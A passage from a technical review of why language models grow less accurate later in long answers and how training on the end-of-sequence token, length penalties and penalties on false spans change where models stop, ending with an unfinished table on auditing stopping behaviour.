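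| Stopping rule | True facts | False facts | Share true | False facts removed | True facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 24.3 | 45% | – | – |
| Oracle | 8.2 | 1.8 | 82% | 92% | 58% |
| EOS in top 5 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58% | 75% | 57% |
| EOS in top 10 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 70% | 94% | 81% |
| Drop in consistency (middle setting) | 9.1 | 4.3 | 68% | 82% | 54% |

The later text was less accurate. Of the facts the top-5 rule removed, 62% were false, compared with 42% of those it kept. But even the oracle lost more than half of the true facts, because many came after the drift point. Similarly, in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), cutting the last sentences of image descriptions raised precision by 1.4 points but lowered recall by 4.8 points.

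Accuracy can also improve without much shortening. When Spataru and colleagues generated five candidates for each sentence and kept the most consistent one, 53% of facts were true and the biographies still had 40 facts. Letting the model consult a question-answering system brought little or no benefit. The early-stopping results were less clear outside biographies. On 5,000 general encyclopedia topics, the top-5 rule cut the average text from 223 tokens to 60, but two measures of agreement with the real articles rose and two fell.

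### Why later text is less accurate

Later sentences could be worse for at least three reasons: earlier errors may lead to new ones, a long text may be harder to continue accurately, or the model may run out of facts it knows. A penalty on false spans that removes an early false date would improve the rest of the answer if earlier errors cause later ones, but not if the model has run out of facts, in which case it would do better to stop.

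Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the three explanations separately with GPT-4o. They first asked it for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. The share of true facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of facts grew in proportion to length, the longest biographies had five times as much text as the shortest but about 8.6 times as many false facts. On 140 other subjects, such as viruses, the share of true facts fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

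One experiment tested whether errors cause further errors by putting a mistake into the first sentence and having the model continue. In the example given, Harrison Ford's date of birth is off by a year and a day. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but accuracy over everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. The test was mild, because about 83% of the facts in the altered first sentences were still true, and a wrong birthday has little bearing on an actor's films. A wrong profession might have led to more errors in the text that followed.

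To test the second explanation, they asked for a section of varying length on the person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, accuracy in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The third test kept the total length at 400 words and varied the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts about a topic and fills the remaining length with guesses. This explanation fits all their results, but they inferred which facts GPT-4o had learned from what it wrote, and they tested only that model.

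Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, got a different result on a task in which the model cannot run out of facts. The model had to write the complement of a DNA strand, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. The researchers changed letters it had already written, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had it write the next letter again. Errors in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be correct. Errors across the whole answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

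Estimated accuracy also fell as length increased, even with the share of earlier errors held fixed. The fall was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95% of it came in the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues call this a limited background effect, but it is most of the 0.50 fall they found without holding earlier errors fixed. They estimated the effect from differences between answers and did not change length directly.

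The two experiments probably gave conflicting results because their tasks differ. In the DNA task, the letters already written indicate which rule the model should follow and how far it has got. The career section of a biography depends much less on the exact date of birth.

Summaries are an intermediate case, because the source supplies the facts but the model has to keep using it. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B with sources of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B often scored lowest near the beginning instead, and scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered.

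By the last sentence, Llama gave its own earlier text nearly four times as much attention as in the first and middle sentences, while Mistral's attention stayed about the same. This is a correlation across very few models. But when Yang and colleagues had Llama summarise the source in pieces and then merge the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, so the decline is not an unavoidable result of writing a long summary.

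Another way to separate missing knowledge from the effects of a long answer is to ask for the same fact alone and as part of a longer answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote 3,000 questions on 600 topics and put each to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, once alone and once in a request for five facts together. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts, and more often both wrong, so missing knowledge was the larger problem. The models got most of the remaining facts right when asked for them alone but wrong in the longer answer.

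In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first requested fact to 30% for the fifth. The request set the order, so the models could not put their best-known facts first. Part of the fall could still be because the fifth question tended to be harder. After three wrong facts in a row, the next was right 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four right ones. This difference would also appear if some topics were harder than others.

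### Do larger models drift more?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that drift gets worse as models grow. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen3-0.6B's estimated error rate was 63% at the start of an answer and rose by a relative 14% by the end. Qwen3-32B's started at 11% and rose by a relative 153%. These estimates imply final error rates of roughly 72% and 28%, so the larger model was still far more accurate throughout. A longer answer from a better model can therefore be safer overall, even though its later sentences are much less reliable than its first ones.

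Chakrabarti also found that a false claim was more likely after another false claim than after a true one. The ratio grew with model size, from 1.08 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B. To test whether earlier false claims caused later ones, he compared the smaller model's probabilities with a stronger model's at each step. Where the two differed greatly, he made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens for which the difference was unusually large or small, while keeping the average difference fixed. The rest of the answer then contained 35% to 74% fewer false claims, with almost no change in length.

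This shows that much of the later error can be avoided without changing the length of the text. It is weaker evidence that the first error caused the later ones, because the stronger model also influenced the later choices directly. A narrower version, which acted only between the end of one false claim and the start of the next claim, prevented 21% to 60% of second false claims, but it too could steer the model towards a safer subject.

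*From Architecture to Output* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. In three chat models answering questions about obscure subjects, replacing the first error halved the number of later errors, whether or not the replacement was true. The models had rarely learned the correct answer. Missing knowledge would explain the first error, and the model's tendency to stay consistent with its guess would explain some of the later ones. A penalty that removed the guess could therefore improve the next few sentences, but it would not give the model more facts to write about.

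### Inside a false span

False words cluster much more tightly than false claims. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured the clustering of false words in RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six language models in which annotators marked the passages that the source contradicted or did not support. About 5.6% of tokens were marked. The next token was marked with probability 0.902 after a marked token and 0.006 after an unmarked one. At these rates, a marked span begins about once every 167 unmarked tokens and lasts about ten tokens on average, though the median was five.

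The ratio is 150 to 1 mostly because a false phrase has several words. If a model wrongly calls a composer "a pupil of Franz Liszt", annotators are likely to mark the whole phrase. Errors in separate claims are much less dependent on each other, as in Chakrabarti's ratios of 1.08 to 1.71. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, and almost none between errors in facts further apart.

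In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, in RAGTruth answers from four open models. A randomly chosen first token of a false span had higher entropy than a randomly chosen faithful token nearly 80% of the time. For later tokens in the span, the figure was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The signal at the first token also varied greatly from answer to answer.

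A model that doesn't know who taught the composer might give "Franz" a probability of 0.30 and divide the rest among other names. Once it has written "Franz", it might give "Liszt" 0.95. The model is uncertain about which teacher to name, so its uncertainty has almost disappeared by the second word, even though the claim is still false. Chakrabarti found the same pattern across whole answers. The model's entropy fell by half within one token of its peak at the first false claim, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A rule that stops the answer when the model is uncertain would therefore have to act at or before the first false token.

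This also affects which token a span penalty pushes on hardest. Gradient ascent would push harder on "Franz" (0.70) than on "Liszt" (0.05), while unlikelihood training would push harder on "Liszt" (0.95) than on "Franz" (0.30). At "Liszt", the model is only completing a name it has already started.

### Uncertainty and extra words

Uncertainty can also make an answer wordy from the start. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any response over three tokens as verbose. They measured accuracy by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, which if anything favours longer responses.

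Concise responses still had higher recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, by 12 percentage points on average. On questions about research papers, Llama 3 70B scored 56% when concise and 28% when verbose. In one exception, Claude 3 Haiku scored 58% when verbose and 49% when concise on a set of questions about long documents. Stronger models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

In the four models that Zhang and colleagues examined for uncertainty, longer responses were also more uncertain. They suggest that when no answer stands out, the model picks a safe opening, such as repeating part of the question. A sentence that starts this way cannot end after one word, so the response grows. Penalising a confident false name could also lengthen responses if it makes a vague opening the most likely choice, but none of these experiments tested that.

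### Longer and just as accurate

Extra text can be as accurate as the rest. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' messages to patients in a more empathetic tone. The models added the most facts to the shortest messages, and most models' precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short messages than on long ones. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short messages and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also increased the number of facts in the short messages, by about 45%, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the claims added under a larger reward for detail were also about as accurate as the rest.

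Across models, longer answers can be more accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between a model's average answer length and its accuracy. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text consisted of headings, background and undisputed legal tests. More capable models probably wrote more and also knew more law, so making a weak model write longer answers would probably not improve its accuracy.

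The opposite correlation, between longer answers and more errors, is just as hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often detected false answers as well as more sophisticated methods did. But long answers may contain more errors because their topics are harder. Suppose a model writes five sentences about well-known composers, with 5% false, and ten about obscure ones, with 30% false, and that accuracy never changes within an answer. Cutting the long answers in half would then leave the share of false sentences at 30%. An error can also lengthen an answer if the model goes on to defend it. In mathematics, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether wrong answers are longer because the problems are harder or because length itself causes errors.

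Zhao and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by requesting answers of different lengths to the same question. Adjusting for length afterwards can create a new error. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked for concise, neutral and detailed answers to the same 50 questions, with the same source documents. The concise answers were the most faithful to the sources. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with scores of 0.71 for concise answers and 0.82 for detailed ones. But the instructions were meant to change length, so the adjustment removed part of the effect under study. The reversal doesn't mean that the detailed answers contained a smaller share of unsupported claims.

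## Training a model to stop at the right point

A model should stop once its answer covers the request and the next claim isn't worth the risk of being false. The earlier stopping rule combines these conditions. With a reward of b = 1 for a true sentence and a penalty of c = 2 for a false one, another sentence is worth writing only if its probability of being true is above 2/3. Once the answer covers the request, a further true sentence adds little, say b = 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 0.95. A model that runs out of reliable facts before it has covered the request should end its answer by identifying what it can't reliably answer.

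### Why average length is a poor guide

Suppose a model has nine reliable facts about one composer and three about another. It should write nine sentences about the first and three about the second, an average of six. If it writes six about each, the average is the same, but it leaves out three facts about the first composer and adds three guesses about the second.

Length can also stay about the same while an answer covers less. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. All four had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers to mention fewer objects that aren't in the picture. They did mention fewer of these, but they also named fewer kinds of object in total, 2.1 to 2.8 per caption compared with 3.2 for the original model. Their captions still had 75 to 93 words, compared with 90 for the original.

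Lee then raised the EOS logit of the original model until it covered the same share of the real objects as each trained version. For three of the four versions, this early stopping alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the fall in false mentions. When Lee matched the number of words instead, early stopping reproduced at most 22%. One version, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original, so comparing caption lengths would not have shown that it covered fewer of the real objects.

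Training had changed what the models mentioned, so making them write more restored little of what they had left out. When Lee lowered the EOS logits of the same three versions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage on the main test, and at least 94% of the added mentions repeated an object already in the caption. The original model's caption for the same image named about half of the missing objects.

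### Removing the push to continue

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) tested whether image-description models can tell when a caption is complete. They measured how strongly different parts of the text influenced the next token in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together for an ordinary word near the end of a caption, but the earlier sentences mattered much more for the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

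Yue and colleagues then changed the input while keeping the caption the same length, and recorded the EOS probability after each sentence. Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, raised the probability. Adding a second image lowered it, as did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model. Caption length alone therefore can't explain when the model stops. They conclude that the model compares the text with what is visible in the image, though noise also makes an image unlike those in training, which could affect stopping in other ways.

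If the model can detect when a caption is complete, training on overly detailed captions may teach it to keep writing anyway. Wherever a caption continues, the −log(1 − p) part of the ordinary loss lowers the stopping probability p, even if the model has already described everything it can detect in the image. Selective EOS Supervision removes that part by leaving EOS out of the softmax at those positions, and keeps the ordinary loss, −log p, where the caption ends.

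The table shows the results after one pass through the training data. "All data" means the full set of 150,000 instruction examples, and "captions" means its 23,000 detailed image descriptions.

| Model | Average length | Captions with a false object | Object mentions that are false | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 79.7 | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |
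| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all data | 76.2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-7B, original | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-7B, captions | 39.9 | 27.0% | 13.2% | 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 87.2 | 38.0% | 11.1% | 66.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2, captions | 62.2 | 27.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% |

Further training with the ordinary loss brought no lasting improvement, so the change in the loss made the difference. Yue and colleagues also measured the EOS probability of LLaVA-1.5-7B directly and found that it rose and then levelled off. After training on all the data, this model no longer mentioned 263 false objects and 104 real ones. Cutting captions short gave a worse trade-off between false objects and coverage. The older LLaVA-7B benefited least. It lost 7.7 points of coverage while the share of false mentions hardly changed, so its captions had mostly become shorter.

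The selective loss also removes a safeguard, the ordinary loss's push to continue. If 20% of training captions stop at a given point, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model's stopping probability there is 0.20. The selective loss is lowest at a probability of 1, because only the captions that stop affect it. An equal mix of the two losses is lowest at 0.33. When Yue and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on instructions from scratch, coverage was 64.8% with the ordinary loss, 55.9% with the selective loss and 57.5% with the mixture.

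The second method keeps the ordinary loss but removes harmful training examples. It scores each example by adding up −log(1 − p) over the positions where the text continues, then subtracting −log p at the end, where p is the model's probability of stopping. Training on a high-scoring example pushes the model strongly to continue and teaches it little about stopping. Removing the highest-scoring 20% cut the share of captions with a false object from 35.4% to 27.0%, but coverage fell from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised the share to 46.6% and the average caption length from 57.8 to 100.6, although the average length of the training examples barely changed.

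Each result comes from one training run. Removing a random 20% of examples changed the average length by 11.1, almost as much as removing the harmful ones did (12.3). But random removal left the share of captions with a false object unchanged, so the improvement in accuracy is more convincing than the change in length.

### Training on the stop token itself

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose outputs became abnormally long because its developers had left the end-of-sequence (EOS) token in the training text but excluded it from the loss. The model then had no examples that raised the probability of EOS, while every other position could still lower it. When the researchers restored the loss on EOS and changed nothing else, the long outputs went away, with little effect on other benchmarks.

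Giving EOS too much weight in training can also make a model stop too soon. In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), researchers trained a model to write medical reports from chest X-rays and measured the EOS probability around the point where the reference report ended. Methods that improved the content of the reports left this probability low. Training on EOS produced a peak at the right position, and giving EOS more weight made the peak higher. The extra weight reduced overlong reports on one dataset, but increasing it further made more reports end too soon.

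### REFA and the early end of bad answers

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from ending answers too early. Some preference-training methods score an answer by its average log probability per token, and lower the score of bad answers. Gupta and colleagues found that this average tends to be higher in longer answers. Suppose a bad answer averages −1.0 per token over 200 tokens, but −1.3 if it ends after 100. The model could then lower the answer's score by ending it early, without learning what was wrong with it.

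To prevent this, REFA adds a penalty for each answer y of length |y|:

λ × (probability of EOS at the end of y) × max(0, L − |y|)

L is the length of the longest answer to the same question. If an answer has 200 tokens, L is 500 and the EOS probability is 0.80, then λ = 0.00005 gives a penalty of 0.012. The penalty applies to both good and bad answers, so it also discourages short answers that are already complete.

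The argument for the shortcut and the claim that PPO lengthens wrong answers have the same gap. An update can't change the length of an answer that is already written, so the correlation between length and average log probability doesn't show that models learn to cut bad answers short.

After three rounds of REFA training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 60.3% of comparisons by a judge on AlpacaEval 2, or 52.2% after an adjustment for length. A rival method, SPPO, scored 39.9% and 38.8%. But REFA also trains the model on several good and bad answers at once, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the EOS penalty. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, adding the penalty improved the win rates. They were best overall at a moderate λ, and higher values made answers longer. Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether the added text was true.

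Gupta and colleagues also tried two other terms. One adds −λ log(probability of EOS) at the end of each training answer, which made the model's answers shorter. The other discourages EOS before a fixed length budget and encourages it afterwards. Average length moved towards the budget as λ grew, but strict enforcement lowered the win rate. They note that a fixed budget can stretch an answer past its natural end when the question needs only a short one.

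### ESTAR: proposing a stop and checking it

A reasoning model often reaches its final answer long before it stops reasoning. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at different points and asked for an answer. On MATH500, 71% of the reasoning texts had reached their final answer by the halfway point.

ESTAR teaches Qwen3-8B where to stop. The researchers split each reasoning text into sentences and forced an answer after each one. Where that answer matched the final one, they inserted a special stop mark, up to five times per text, and trained the model on the marked texts. When the final answer was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer, let it continue, and marked the corrected text in the same way.

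Reinforcement learning came next. Whenever the model wrote a stop mark, the system again forced an answer, and it cut the reasoning at the first mark that led to the correct answer. Accuracy made up half of the reward's weight, correct format a quarter and stopping early a quarter. The system gave the early-stopping reward only at the mark where it cut the text, so stopping early with a wrong answer earned no bonus.

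In use, the model stops only if a separate classifier accepts its proposal to stop. The classifier uses the token probabilities and how often the leading answer has changed to estimate the probability that the answer has settled, and accepts the stop only if that probability is at least 0.9. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens for the full system, ordinary GRPO, and GRPO plus a length penalty.

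| Test | GRPO | Length penalty | ESTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical exam questions) | 78.1%; 2,732 | 76.6%; 1,325 | 77.1%; 388 |
| JAMA (medical cases) | 57.8%; 2,634 | 55.4%; 1,872 | 56.1%; 352 |
| MATH500 | 94.0%; 3,962 | 92.4%; 3,190 | 93.8%; 635 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%; 9,871 | 66.7%; 7,324 | 70.0%; 3,788 |

ESTAR shortened answers far more than the length penalty did and was more accurate on all four tests. But the AIME difference is a single problem, and Wang and colleagues made the stop-mark training examples from MATH500, so the MATH500 row isn't an independent test. Much of the improvement also came from the classifier, which cut USMLE answers to 549 tokens at 76.8% accuracy without any training of the model.

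An exam question has one answer, and the system can test whether it has settled, but a biography has no single answer to test. The model could also be confident in a false date, and that date would pass the classifier's test once it had settled.

### Penalties on length

Length penalties are simpler because they need no judgement about content. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a penalty for long answers. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then changes steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 after it.

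*DAPO* reports adding changes one at a time to GRPO training of Qwen2.5-32B. Ignoring cut-off answers instead of punishing them raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. A change to GRPO's clipping then raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. According to the paper, punishing every cut-off answer had penalised sound reasoning just for being long. This also fits the theory, in which penalties on cut-off answers favour stopping. But the gains depend on the order of the changes, and they don't show where the answers ended.

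Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let the strength of the penalty change during training. For an answer of length L and a target length T, the reward is

r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After each step, λ rises if the average answer was longer than the target and falls if it was shorter, within limits of 0 and 1. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 8,000 earns 0.9 when λ = 0.1.

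The reward can't go below −1, and wrong answers already get −1, so the penalty affects only correct ones. A model that can't solve a problem therefore gets no extra reward for stopping sooner. When λ = 1, a correct answer three times as long as the target gets the same reward as a wrong one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics. It shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers from 15,727 tokens to 5,873, while accuracy rose slightly, from 33.1% to 33.9%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost one point of accuracy with a target of 12,000 tokens. With a target of 8,000, its answers shrank from 19,553 tokens to 12,042 and its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.1%. Most of the loss was on harder problems. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.5% on AIME 2025, but only from 93.8% to 91.1% on the easier AMC problems. A fixed penalty with the same target gave almost the same result, so adjusting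 λ didn't protect the useful reasoning.

### Predicting how much text is left

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate network to predict, at every token, how much text remains. They assign a cost of 1 − γ to each token, where γ is just below 1, and discount later costs by γ per token. If n tokens remain, the total is

V = −(1 − γ^n)

With γ = 0.999, V is −0.10 when 100 tokens remain and −0.63 when 1,000 remain. The training data is easy to collect, because every sampled answer shows how many tokens were left at each position.

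The decoding software can use these predictions to favour words that lead to shorter answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.6% with the predictions and 28.6% with a higher EOS logit, with answers of about 306 tokens in both cases. Raising the EOS logit makes stopping more likely whether or not the model has finished its calculation, while the predictions can steer it towards a shorter solution from the start. Using the predictions made decoding 1.9 times slower, even when the software skipped the steps where the model was nearly certain of the next word.

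Shorter answers were still less accurate on hard problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 60.0% with 6,595 tokens. ART, a version that other researchers had trained with a length penalty, scored 51.3% with 5,599 tokens. When the predictions guided the original model's word choice, it scored 54.2% with 5,611 tokens, avoiding about a third of ART's loss in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the predictions would make a better training signal than one penalty at the end of an answer, which doesn't identify the tokens that made the answer long. With a prediction at every token, the signal for each choice is the same kind of prediction error that PPO uses, with the token's penalty as the reward and γ as the discount.

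Suppose a model predicts that it will write 500 more tokens. If it writes "Wait" and the prediction rises to 1,000, the signal is about −0.24. If it writes "Therefore" and the prediction falls to 100, the signal is about +0.30. A single penalty at the end would apply equally to both words if they appeared in the same answer. Separate predictions for length and correctness should also make the updates less noisy.

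No training run has tested this argument yet. Zhang and colleagues used the predictions only during decoding and left reinforcement learning to future work. They also propose a version that spreads credit over the tokens without changing which answer earns the most reward. This might help a model learn faster, but it wouldn't change the best stopping point. In either version, the network predicts length, not truth, so a true sentence and a false one of the same length would receive the same penalty.

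### Four designs for penalties on false spans

The mechanisms suggest four ways to penalise false statements without making the model stop at the wrong point. No experiment described so far fully tests any of them, so their benefits for factual writing are predictions.

| Design | Nearest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Leave EOS out of negative updates | Masked stop tokens in distillation; Selective EOS Supervision | The same with penalties on false statements |
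| Give EOS its own reward | ESTAR's reward for a correct early stop | A reward based on whether the next claim would be true |
| Teach EOS after the last supported sentence | ESTAR's inserted stop marks; extra EOS weight in medical reports | Cutting factual answers at that point |
| Pair span penalties with credit for true content | Rewards for accuracy and detail on whole answers | Credit and penalties on separate spans |

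Ignoring the penalty on sampled EOS tokens is not enough to leave EOS out of negative updates. When equally penalised answers reach the same sentence end, those that stop lower the EOS logit by as much as those that continue raise it. Ignoring the penalty on the sampled EOS tokens removes only the decrease, so the model would learn to stop sooner, whether or not the next sentence was true.

Selective EOS Supervision avoids that imbalance by removing EOS from the softmax where the text continues, but it doesn't prevent squeezing. In the earlier example, the probability of EOS would fall from 0.05 to 0.021 instead of 0.023, because the most likely token's logit still rises and the EOS logit no longer does. A safer version would add a term that holds the total stopping probability near its original value at sentence ends, much as *Antislop* holds other logits in place. This would at least keep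 a penalty on content from accidentally changing when the model stops.

A separate reward for EOS would teach a better stopping point. ESTAR does this for reasoning, and Self-Rewarding PPO showed that moving a reward to EOS can end runaway growth in length. For factual writing, the system could sample four possible next sentences after the model stops, check them, and set the EOS reward to the negative of their average score. If one is true and three are false, with b = 1 and c = 2, continuing would have earned (1 − 6)/4 = −1.25 on average, so EOS would earn +1.25. If all four were true and relevant, stopping would earn −1. The extra sampling and fact-checking would take a lot of computation, and looking only one sentence ahead would miss cases where a weak sentence leads to better ones.

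Ordinary training is enough to teach a model to produce EOS after its last supported sentence. Suppose the model writes a six-sentence biography in which only the first, second and fourth sentences are true. Cutting it after the fourth would leave the false third sentence, so the training example should drop that too and put EOS after the three true sentences. The example would then show where the model's reliable knowledge ran out, provided that the true sentences weren't lucky guesses. The main danger is that the model learns to write less about everything. Llama made fewer supported claims after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on its most accurate answers. Mixing in long answers about well-known subjects should help the model learn to match the length of an answer to its knowledge of the subject.

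The fourth design rewards true statements as well as penalising false ones. Rewards of this kind on whole answers have already produced fuller answers without a larger share of false claims. When spans are scored separately, the reward also has to apply to the choice to continue. One way is to give the first token of each sentence a reward of b if the sentence is true and −c if it is false. With b = 1 and c = 2, starting a sentence that has a 60% chance of being true receives an average reward of −0.2, so training favours stopping. At 80% the average is +0.4, so training favours continuing. A penalty on the false date itself would then train the model not to write that date, and the reward on the first token would train it whether to start the sentence.

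The credit should go only to relevant sentences, or the model will fill its answers with safe but irrelevant ones. It also needs reliable checking. Lee recommends rewarding coverage of verified objects as one way to keep image descriptions complete. Lee also tried restoring missing objects without verification, by appending those that the original model had named with high confidence. This recovered nearly all of the lost coverage, but only 41% to 45% of the added objects were in the picture.

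## Auditing whether a model stops at the right point

Average answer length is a poor guide to whether a model stops at the right point, because longer answers to hard questions can offset shorter answers to easy ones. Auditors therefore have to look at where individual answers end.

### What a developer can measure

The most direct method is to measure the stopping probability at fixed prefixes. A prefix is the prompt plus the answer up to some point, such as the end of a sentence. The developer cuts a set of answers at every sentence end, runs each prefix through the model before and after training, and records the total stopping probability. Because both versions of the model receive the same text, any difference in that probability comes from the change in the model.

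Yang and colleagues point out that the probability of stopping at a given prefix differs from the share of answers that end naturally. If the probability at every sentence end fell from 0.20 to 0.02, the average answer would grow from 5 sentences to 50. With a limit of 300 sentences, more than 99% of answers would still end naturally.

Averaging over all prefixes can also hide changes, because a fall in the probability of stopping at the end of complete answers can cancel a rise in the middle of incomplete ones. The developer should average the two groups separately. The effect of a change also depends on the starting probability. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 adds five sentences to the average answer, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 adds about 0.2. The trained model may also no longer write text like the prefixes, for example if they contain a false date that it has learned to avoid. Taking prefixes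 from both versions of the model reduces this problem.

The truncation rate is easier to measure, but it depends on the token limit as well as the model. *What Broke & Why* describes a Countdown run in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. A limit of 1,024 cut off about 3%. Answers can also double in length without reaching the limit, so a low truncation rate does not rule out growth. In *PAEC* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, the rate started at about one in ten and soon fell. The paper concludes that uncontrolled growth in length is unlikely to explain its gains in accuracy, but its separate plot of length is also needed to support this.

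Average length is easier to interpret alongside the truncation rate. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the truncation rate from 22.55% to 6.54% at a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. If each truncated answer counted as the full limit, the answers that ended naturally averaged roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after training, and nearly all of the fall in average length came from fewer answers reaching the limit. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) plots the truncation rate beside accuracy, which helps readers see whether accuracy rose as more answers finished.

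If software ends some answers early, the developer should also record how long they would have been. *ESPO* (2026), which adds early stopping to PPO, does this by letting each answer run to its end and ignoring the tokens after the cut. The full answers were about as long as those under ordinary PPO, while the cut versions were much shorter. The reduction in length therefore came from the cutting rule, not from the model learning to stop sooner. The paper also tracks how many correct answers the rule would have wrongly cut off.

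Measuring length separately for correct and wrong answers shows whether wrong answers are getting longer, but the averages can also shift when answers move between the groups. For example, correct answers might average 300 tokens and wrong ones 800. If the model now gets a question right that it used to get wrong, using 500 tokens both times, both averages rise although no answer has changed length. To avoid this, the developer can group questions by how often the original model solved them and compare answer lengths on the same questions before and after training.

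To measure late stopping, the developer can count the tokens a model writes after its answer is complete. In mathematics, these are the tokens after the first correct result, though some of them may be a useful check. This count doesn't detect answers that end too soon. A biography has no single point of completion, so the developer would need a list of facts that it should cover. The developer also has to keep the prompt the same, because Yang and colleagues found that a model trained with one prompt template could write shorter answers when tested with another.

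Measuring accuracy at each sentence position shows whether later sentences are less reliable. But only long answers reach the later positions, so the comparison should cover the same subjects before and after training. This measurement also excludes what the model would have written if it had continued. The developer can test that by blocking the stop token where an answer ended, sampling the next sentence and checking whether it is accurate.

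### A test that isolates a span penalty

These measurements can show that a model stops differently after training, but not that a penalty on false spans caused the change. To test that, the developer needs runs that start from the same model and use the same answers in the same order. One run has no penalty on content, another penalises false spans, and a third applies an equal penalty to random spans. The developer does each run twice, once without penalising EOS and once with an added penalty on the EOS of every answer that contains a false span.

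The random spans control for the disturbance that any penalty causes. They should come from claims that a checker found true, so that they don't overlap with the false spans. They should also resemble the false spans in length and position, because penalising the opening word of a sentence can affect EOS directly. The penalties are equal when they push the logits equally. Matching the number of tokens isn't enough, because the push depends on each token's probability. Penalising true claims will probably make the model less accurate, so this run is useful only as a control.

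Biographies written without a source would suit the test, because some people are much better known than others. Before training, the developer cuts a separate set of biographies at each sentence end and has the original model write ten next sentences for each cut. With the earlier threshold of 2/3, a sentence end counts as low-knowledge if fewer than seven of the ten are true. After training, the developer records every model's stopping probability at these points. Each model then writes new biographies under a generous token limit, and the checker counts true and false claims.

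The table gives the main possible results for penalties on false spans.

| Stopping probability at low-knowledge sentence ends, compared with no penalty | Interpretation |
|---|---|
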